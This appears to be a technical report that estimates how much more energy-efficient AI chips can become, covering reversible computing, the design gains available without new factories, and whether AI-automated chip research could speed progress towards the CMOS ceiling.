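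Cooling a chip lowers the Landauer limit, but refrigeration uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves. At 4 kelvin (−269°C), the minimum energy to erase a bit is about 75 times lower than at room temperature. An ideal refrigerator needs 74 joules of electricity to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to 300, which brings the total to 75 joules and exactly cancels the saving. Real refrigerators need more. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the minimum energy to flip at 4 kelvin, but refrigeration takes away much of its claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

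External memory is a more immediate obstacle, and the CMOS ceiling mostly excludes it. Reading a 16-bit number from external memory takes about 80 picojoules, as noted earlier, so reading a 4-bit number takes about 20. If a chip uses each 4-bit number 1,000 times before fetching another, memory adds 20 femtojoules to every operation. The rest of the chip now uses 51 femtojoules per operation, as Rubin's rating implies, for a total of 71. Bringing the rest of the chip to the CMOS ceiling would cut its share from 51 femtojoules to 0.2, but the total would still be 20.2, so energy efficiency would improve only 3.5-fold. For a chip that already used each number 10,000 times, the total would fall from 53 femtojoules to 2.2, a 24-fold improvement.

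Removing heat is a separate constraint. Suppose a new process makes transistors and wires a fifth as long and wide. The same area then holds 25 times as many circuits. If each uses a fifth as much energy because its wires are shorter, the area gives off five times as much heat at the same clock speed. Rubin already dissipates more than 900 watts per compute die. To keep the heat manageable, engineers would have to lower the voltage, slow the clock or leave some circuits idle. Heat therefore limits operations per second from each piece of silicon, and so operations per dollar, more directly than it limits operations per joule.

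Better cooling and power management can still help a data centre get more computing from the same electricity. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Rubin systems accept cooling liquid at 45°C, which often makes chillers unnecessary. Hardware that smooths out peaks in demand also cut peak power during training by 13 percent. NVIDIA expects these and other system changes to fit up to 40 percent more GPUs under the same power limit, without better transistors.

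### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy than the limit. Such a computer would use reversible logic, in which the outputs always determine the inputs. A reversible version of an AND gate, for example, passes on both inputs along with the answer. These extra bits accumulate, and discarding them would count as erasure. The circuit instead copies the final answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the extra bits to their starting values.

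Saving energy also requires charging the wires more gradually, because ordinary switching turns all of the energy into heat. In adiabatic logic, the supply voltage rises and falls slowly, and most of the charge flows back to the supply. Doubling the time for each step roughly halves the energy lost.

*RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing adiabatic circuits, notes that a gate that erases a bit in such a circuit loses the full CV² of its wire, not kT ln 2. For a 240-nanometre wire at 0.7 volts, that is about 8,000 times the Landauer limit. Running calculations backwards also takes extra steps. Suppose an ordinary circuit charges 100 wires and wastes 100 units of energy. A reversible version erases 5 of the bits, losing 5 units, and recovers 90 percent of the energy from the other 95, losing 9.5. Running the calculation backwards doubles the 9.5 to 19. The reversible circuit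 therefore wastes 24 units, about a quarter as much as the ordinary one, even though it recovers 90 percent of the energy at almost every step.

Slower circuits also need more silicon to do the same work. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2023 that an H100 cost $30,000 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If reversible chips cost as much, used a tenth of the energy per operation and ran at a tenth of the speed, a buyer would need ten of them to replace one H100. That would save $2,700 on electricity over five years but add $270,000 to the cost of the chips. Reversible chips therefore make sense only where electricity is far scarcer than chips, or if chips become much cheaper.

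The most advanced test chip comes from the startup Vaire Computing. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that its Ice River chip, made on a 22-nanometre process, achieved an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, with data running at 500 megahertz. A factor of 1.41 means an energy saving of 29 percent, consistent with the figure of about 30 percent in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*.

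Researchers at MIT had shown reversible logic working in the 1990s. Ice River also has the energy-recovering power supply on the chip itself, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. This matters because the supply can easily waste more energy than the logic saves. Vaire's engineers put most of their effort into the supply and kept the logic simple, with only shift registers and adders, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*.

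The 30 percent energy saving on Ice River's adder is less than a chip designer gets from moving to a newer process, and Ice River uses an old 22-nanometre one. FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones. That is about 12 doublings of efficiency, and the adder's saving amounts to about half a doubling. Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip for 2027 or 2028, but so far it has made only a proof of concept.

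Other designs could, in theory, save more energy. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) analyses a circuit that stores energy in special inductors and finds that it could recycle 29/30 of its energy from one clock tick to the next, roughly a 30-fold saving. However, *Brain Efficiency*, a post that compares brains with chips, argues that reversible signalling along electronic wires requires superconductors, and that these will be impractical for the foreseeable future. Ice River shows that ordinary wires can return some of their energy, but nobody has demonstrated a working processor that recycles close to 29/30 of its energy.

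### What design can gain without new factories

The parts of Ho and colleagues' formula show which savings designers can make with the transistors they have. The next table compares today's values with the middle of each range. Today's wire length is their estimate for the H100, 240 nanometres. About 900 transistors switch in a 4-bit operation, assuming that a tenth of the H100's 148,000 transistors per 16-bit operation switch and that a 4-bit operation needs a sixteenth as many to switch.

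| Change | Saving in wire energy | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| From 900 to 300 switches per operation | 3-fold | Better design |
| From 0.7 to 0.5 volts | 2-fold | Better design, slower circuits and more silicon |
| From 0.5 to 0.24 volts | 4-fold | Transistors that work well at lower voltages |
| From 240 to 49 nanometres of wire | 5-fold | Mostly smaller transistors |
| From 2 to 0.63 picofarads per centimetre | 3-fold | New materials around and in the wires |

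Before rounding, these savings multiply to about 400-fold. That exceeds the 240-fold room for improvement in the whole chip because wires use only part of the energy, so the split is rough. Design accounts for a factor of about six, similar to Dally's forecast of another factor of 10 from better data movement, sparsity and number formats. Better placement would save a little more by shortening wires, and designers could save further energy by building chips for a single task, with even fewer switches per operation.

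If design supplies a factor of 6 to 10, new devices and materials have to supply the remaining 24 to 40. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that the stacked transistors in IBM's latest research chip are up to 70 percent more energy-efficient than those in the 2-nanometre chip IBM presented in 2021, and that the new chip could reach the market within about five years. Gaining a factor of 24 to 40 would take six or seven improvements of that size. AI can help invent them, but each also needs experiments, new machines and working factories.

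Better design can contribute even less above the CMOS ceiling. Removing nearly all control logic might reduce the switches per operation from 300 to 30, but getting down to 5 erasures requires reversible logic. No layout can remove the factor of 60 for reliable switching, since it comes from thermal noise. An AI system that only improves designs for existing factories can therefore gain about one of the 6.6 orders of magnitude between Rubin and the Landauer limit. That amounts to about 30 to 40 successive gains of 6 percent, while going from Rubin to the CMOS ceiling would take more than 90.

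## Whether design gains compound and how much sooner limits could be reached

Chips can still become about 240 times as efficient before they reach the CMOS ceiling, and at a fixed number format their efficiency has been growing about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach the ceiling in 16 years. They would reach it sooner if each improvement sped up the next. That could happen because more efficient chips can run more AI researchers on the same electricity, but whether it does depends on how much harder each new improvement is to find.

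### Three feedback loops

Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites this as an example of a feedback loop in an older technology. But people still did most of the research, and their number didn't grow in proportion to chip speed.

Writing for Forethought in 2025, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider what would happen if AI did all of the research. They describe three loops, which differ in the work AI takes over.

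| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Research at NVIDIA, TSMC, ASML and similar companies | Many months to bring new technology into factories and print chips | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵ with energy captured on Earth |

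Each percentage is a rough judgement of the chance that a loop would accelerate by itself once AI did all of its work, assuming that neither regulation nor conflict interfered. Forethought puts the chance at about 75 percent for software and chip technology together.

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first. AI companies can generate their own training data for it and test most ideas entirely on computers. Chip research is harder to automate because its tasks are more varied, much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice, and many experiments involve physical materials.

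The chip technology loop covers much more than chip design, including manufacturing research, which takes longer to produce gains than new designs do. Forethought therefore expects AI developers to turn to chip design once the quickest software gains run out, and to slower kinds of hardware research later. Its 65 percent estimate covers all of this research together, so it doesn't apply to a company that uses AI only to improve designs.

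### The condition for acceleration

Suppose that AI does all the research on chips, and that the amount it does each year rises in proportion to chip efficiency. Let r be the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Doubling efficiency then requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But after each doubling, AI also gets through twice as much work per year. Therefore

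time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the last, so if the first takes two years, the next three take 1.4 years, one year and about eight months. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and efficiency keeps doubling at a constant pace. If r is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the time stretches from two years to four and then eight.

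An extreme version of this model dates from 1985. Solomonoff imagined that AI took over the work behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, as Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Each doubling would double the AI's speed, so if the first took two years, the next would take one year and the one after six months. Computing speed would become infinite after four years. In this example each doubling takes the same amount of work, as if r were infinite, whereas Moore's law has needed more and more labour and capital. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real process to reach infinity. The question is how far chips would follow such a curve before something stopped them.

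The formula also assumes that people no longer hold up the research. If engineers still do a tenth of the work at their old pace, research can't become more than ten times as fast, however good the AI is. *The AI explosion might never happen*, a more conservative assessment on LessWrong, summarises an earlier forecast by Davidson of how long the move to full automation might take. His median was 2.9 years from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with an 80 percent interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

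### Returns to research across the chip industry

The best-known evidence on r comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper concludes that research productivity has fallen sharply, and people often cite this result as a reason to doubt explosive growth.

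The same figure can support the opposite conclusion. An 18-fold rise in researchers is 4.2 doublings. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the research, counts 25 doublings of density since the early 1970s. If research effort grew steadily, cumulative effort grew at about the same rate as the number of researchers, so

r = 25 ÷ 4.2 = 6.0

With the 25-fold rise in researchers that Equitable Growth cites, r is 5.4. Forethought estimates that r is about 5 for operations per dollar, counting all spending on hardware research. At r = 5, each doubling would take 57 percent as long as the last.

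These returns didn't produce an explosion in the past because the number of researchers rose only 18-fold while density rose about 33 million-fold. The feedback argument for AI relies on the assumption that the amount of research would grow in proportion to density.

This also resolves an apparent contradiction with *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which cites Bloom and colleagues as evidence that semiconductor progress can't sustain itself without an ever-increasing research effort. That is true if the number of researchers stays fixed, and it is compatible with an r of 5. The disagreement is about whether AI can supply the extra research effort.

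Equitable Growth objects to the word "harder" because the latest doubling took chips from 32 million to 64 million times their 1970 density, and it would be odd if that took no more work than the first doubling. This is a fair point about wording, but it doesn't change r, which already compares doublings with doublings.

A more serious problem is that the industry's research requires test wafers, clean rooms and prototype machines as well as thinking. If more thinking can partly make up for fewer experiments, and AI increases only the thinking, then r must be multiplied by thinking's share of research. If r is 5 for all research, thinking must make up more than 20 percent of it for progress to accelerate. Forethought makes a similar adjustment and still considers an r above 1 likely.

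Researchers who work at the same time also duplicate each other's efforts. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from an exponent of 0.4 for this effect, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.32 times as fast (2^0.4). Doubling the pace would take 5.7 times as many researchers. The 0.4 is weak evidence about chips because it comes from a chess program, Stockfish, which was used because it had the best data.

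Speeding up progress by spending more is even harder. *GATE* uses an exponent of 0.14 for spending on hardware research, which it estimates at roughly $100 billion a year. With that exponent, doubling the pace would take 141 times as much money, or about $14 trillion a year. AI could make a faster pace affordable only by making research labour far cheaper.

Duplication slows the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. If r is 5 and the value for researchers is 0.4, each doubling takes 80 percent (0.57^0.4) as long as the last, compared with 57 percent without duplication. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the conventional model infers an explosion from historical growth rates alone. Those rates can suggest whether progress would accelerate, but the difference between the two percentages shows that they are a poor guide to how quickly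 it would do so.

### Returns to design alone

The industry's r of 5 or 6 doesn't apply directly to design, because much of the industry's progress came from smaller transistors. There are two rough ways to estimate r for design.

One way to estimate r for design is to start from design's share of past progress. In Google's TPUs, design supplied between a third and two-thirds of the doublings. If design effort grew as fast as the industry's research as a whole, r for design is the same share of 5, or 1.7 to 3.3. On this estimate, AI-assisted design would accelerate. The same calculation gives 0.4 for Bitcoin chips, where design supplied only 8 percent of the doublings.

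The other way uses the growth of design effort itself. According to Wong and colleagues' figures, the effort to design a leading chip grows by about 25 percent a year, or 0.32 doublings. The TPUs improved 1.22-fold a year apart from gains due to the manufacturing process and shorter number formats. That is 0.29 doublings a year, so

r = 0.29 ÷ 0.32 = 0.9

If design contributed only a third of the doublings at a fixed number format, or 1.15-fold a year, r is 0.6. If shorter number formats count as design, r is 1.3, but those gains are nearly used up. On this estimate, design by itself would accelerate barely, if at all.

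Neither estimate is good enough to settle whether design gains compound. The first assumes that design effort grew no faster than research across the whole industry, which seems doubtful given how quickly chips have become more complex. The second uses the design effort for a single leading chip, but much of that effort goes into things other than efficiency, such as new features and verification, so it understates the returns. A reasonable range for r in design is about 0.6 to 3.3, and there is no strong reason to put r above 1.

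Some computer architects expect AI to find improvements that people have missed. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues that academics favour novel mechanisms that rarely ship, while companies favour small, safe changes to proven designs. It proposes a system in which language models generate ideas and a custom pipeline assesses thousands of candidate architectures a week. It predicts that the results would be "transformatively better" than those of general-purpose models. If large savings lie in designs that companies considered too risky, past returns underestimate what AI could achieve. Del Sozzo and colleagues more cautiously write that specialised circuits have kept performance rising "at least temporarily".

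The remaining room for improvement limits design gains more than r does. With existing factories, better design can probably make chips another 6 to 10 times as efficient, which is about three doublings. At 1.22-fold a year, a tenfold gain would take 11.6 years. If r were 2 and no progress were lost to duplication, the first doubling would take 3.5 years and each later one 71 percent as long as the last, so the tenfold gain would take about 8 years. The acceleration would bring that gain about three and a half years sooner, then end because design would have little left to improve.

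### Experiments, factories and power

The wider loop, which includes manufacturing research, has much more room for gains but faces longer delays. Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time one pass through a feedback loop takes. It ranges from seconds for improving the software around a model, to months for finding a better way to train one, to decades for designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the method that prints today's most advanced chips.

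Forethought replies that AI will automate the fastest parts of each loop first, then help shorten the slower ones. It also considers basic materials science a smaller source of progress than chip design and ASML's research. Materials science may have contributed less in the past, but new devices and materials have to supply most of the remaining 240-fold gain, so slow experiments will matter more as chips approach the ceiling.

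Factories impose a similar delay. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time each generation takes shrinks towards zero quickly enough. That can't happen if every generation of chips takes at least a fixed number of months to make and install, however much each generation improves.

Even with a fixed generation time, growth could be very fast if each generation brought more doublings than the last. If chips take 21 months per generation, as in the earlier example with a three-month design phase, and the first generation brings one doubling, the second two and the third four, chips would be 128 times as efficient after just over five years. The fourth generation would take them past the ceiling. But the third generation's four doublings would be a 16-fold gain, and even Ironwood, an unusually large step, was only 5.6 times as efficient as the TPU before it.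 Ord thinks it more plausible that each generation brings a similar proportional gain, which would lead to faster exponential growth once the generation time stops falling.

Forethought argues that the chip technology loop improves chips without needing more factories. This argument is convincing for design but weaker for a new manufacturing process, which needs new machines and often new buildings.

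Shortages of power, memory and money could also slow the loop by limiting the total compute available for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues warn that power, capital or broader economic growth may constrain the growth of compute. Most of the recent growth in total compute has come from making more chips, so if data centre construction stalled, AI's research capacity would grow much more slowly even if chips kept improving on schedule.

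The usual reply is that revenue from AI will pay for its expansion. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that twice as much compute can run twice as many models, which could earn almost twice the revenue to spend on more chips. It finds stronger evidence for this feedback loop than for the one in which AI improves algorithms, and expects trillions of dollars of investment.

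*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar loop in an economic model, where higher output funds further research. Progress in one sector also makes research in others more productive. In a simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. So even a weak chip loop could contribute to explosive growth if software drives most of it. The result provides little evidence on whether chip design could sustain explosive growth by itself.

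Revenue can relieve a shortage of money faster than it can relieve a shortage of power plants or memory factories. More efficient chips ease a power shortage, but ease a memory shortage only if they also need less memory.

Software is a useful comparison because AI already does much of the work there. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, though they say the figure has been rising and could soon pass 15 percent. Chip research has longer delays and less automation than software, so it would be surprising if gains from AI-assisted chip design were already self-sustaining.

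### Years to the ceiling

The table shows how long a 200-fold gain would take if chips kept improving 1.53-fold a year, the TPUs' average including the switch to 8-bit numbers. The next column shows how long a 240-fold gain would take, which is the room Rubin has left at 4 bits. It assumes a slower 1.40-fold a year because the ceiling applies to a single number format, so further format changes don't bring chips closer to it.

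| Case | 200-fold at 1.53 a year | 240-fold at 1.40 a year | Assumption about manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend continues | 12.5 years | 16.3 years | New processes and memory arrive at the past pace |
| One-off gain of 6 percent | 12.3 years | 16.1 years | As above, and existing factories can make the better design |
| One-off doubling | 10.8 years | 14.2 years | As above, and the doubling needs no new process |
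| Rate of progress doubles | 6.2 years | 8.1 years | Processes and memory also improve twice as fast |
| Each doubling takes 80 percent as long as the last | 6.7 years | 8.6 years | Factories adopt every improvement as fast as research finds it |

The number of years needed to reach a given gain is the logarithm of that gain divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement factor. At the faster rate of 1.53 times a year, a 200-fold gain takes log 200 ÷ log 1.53, or 12.5 years. A one-off 6 percent gain saves log 1.06 ÷ log 1.53, or 0.14 years, about seven weeks. A one-off doubling saves 1.6 years at the faster rate and 2.1 years at the slower one.

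Doubling the rate of progress saves 6 to 8 years, far more than either one-off gain. But the rate in the table is for the whole chip, so AI has to speed up progress in transistors, memory and packaging as well as design. By *GATE*'s estimate for researchers, doubling the rate would take 5.7 times the usual research effort, and that effort would then have to keep growing as ideas became harder to find.

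The last row of the table uses an r of 5 and the 0.4 for duplication, and assumes the first doubling takes as long as a doubling does today. Its timeline is optimistic about factories, because with room for a 240-fold gain, the seventh doubling would take only six and a half months, less time than chip companies now need to get from tape-out to large-scale use. If every doubling took at least a year, the total time would rise from 8.6 years to 10.

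Uncertainty about the physical limit affects when chips could reach it more than a one-off design gain does. Computing at 4-bit precision could have anywhere from 50-fold to 1,200-fold left to improve, which would take between 11.6 and 21 years at an improvement of 1.40-fold a year. A one-off doubling would shorten that time by about two years.

The table also wrongly treats all sources of progress as interchangeable. Suppose that design can supply a factor of 10 and that new devices and materials must supply the remaining factor of 24. Improvements in manufacturing made TPUs about three times as efficient in eight years, and at that pace a factor of 24 would take 23 years. Design would supply its factor of 10 in 11.6 years at its past pace, or in 5.8 years at twice that pace. Chips would reach the ceiling after 23 years in both cases, because the manufacturing gains would still take that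 long.

AI that speeds up design alone might therefore not make chips reach the CMOS ceiling any sooner, but it would make them more efficient in the meantime. After 5.8 years, design would have contributed a factor of 10 instead of 3.2, so chips would be 3.2 times as efficient as on the old schedule. Chips would reach the ceiling sooner only if AI sped up the work of companies like TSMC and ASML and factories adopted the results.

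The 23-year figure is rough, because some of the gains counted here as design came from better memory and packaging, and the split between a factor of 10 from design and a factor of 24 from manufacturing is uncertain. If design could supply a factor of 40, manufacturing would need to supply only a factor of 6, which would take 13 years at its past pace. Design would need 18.6 years at its past pace, and doubling that pace would bring the ceiling forward by more than five years.

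### Why reaching the limit sooner means an earlier plateau

Faster progress towards a fixed ceiling gives a temporary lead. If one series of chips improves 1.40-fold a year and another makes two years' worth of that progress each year, the faster series is about 15 times as efficient after eight years and reaches the ceiling a few weeks later. By year 12 its lead has shrunk to about fourfold, because the slower chips are still improving. The lead disappears after a little over 16 years, when the slower chips reach the ceiling too.

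Progress would probably slow before chips reached the ceiling. Ord suggests that explosive growth might end in a logistic curve, which starts as an exponential and flattens as it approaches a maximum. On such a curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the room already used up:

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − efficiency ÷ ceiling)

At half the ceiling, chips improve at half their original rate. Starting from Rubin and initially improving 1.40-fold a year, they would take about 23 years to reach 90 percent of the ceiling, compared with 16 years if the rate never fell. The dates in the table are therefore on the early side, even if manufacturing keeps pace. Doubling the initial rate would cut the 23 years to 11.4.

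The returns to research would fall as well. Suppose, for illustration, that r starts at 5 and falls steadily with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. It would drop below 1 after 6.3 doublings, when chips were about 80 times as efficient as Rubin. From then on, each doubling would take longer than the last, although chips would have reached only a third of the ceiling's efficiency. If an AI system designed only for existing factories, with an initial r of 1.7 and a tenfold limit, its progress would start to slow much sooner, after a 2.6-fold gain.

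A plateau in chip efficiency wouldn't stop the growth of effective compute, because software could still improve and the power supply could still grow. But the same growth in computing capacity would require more power. If capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 each year and chips become 1.4 times as efficient, power must grow by a factor of about 1.9 each year. With no further gains in efficiency, power must also grow by a factor of 2.6. After three years, that is nearly 18 times the original power supply instead of about 6.4 times.
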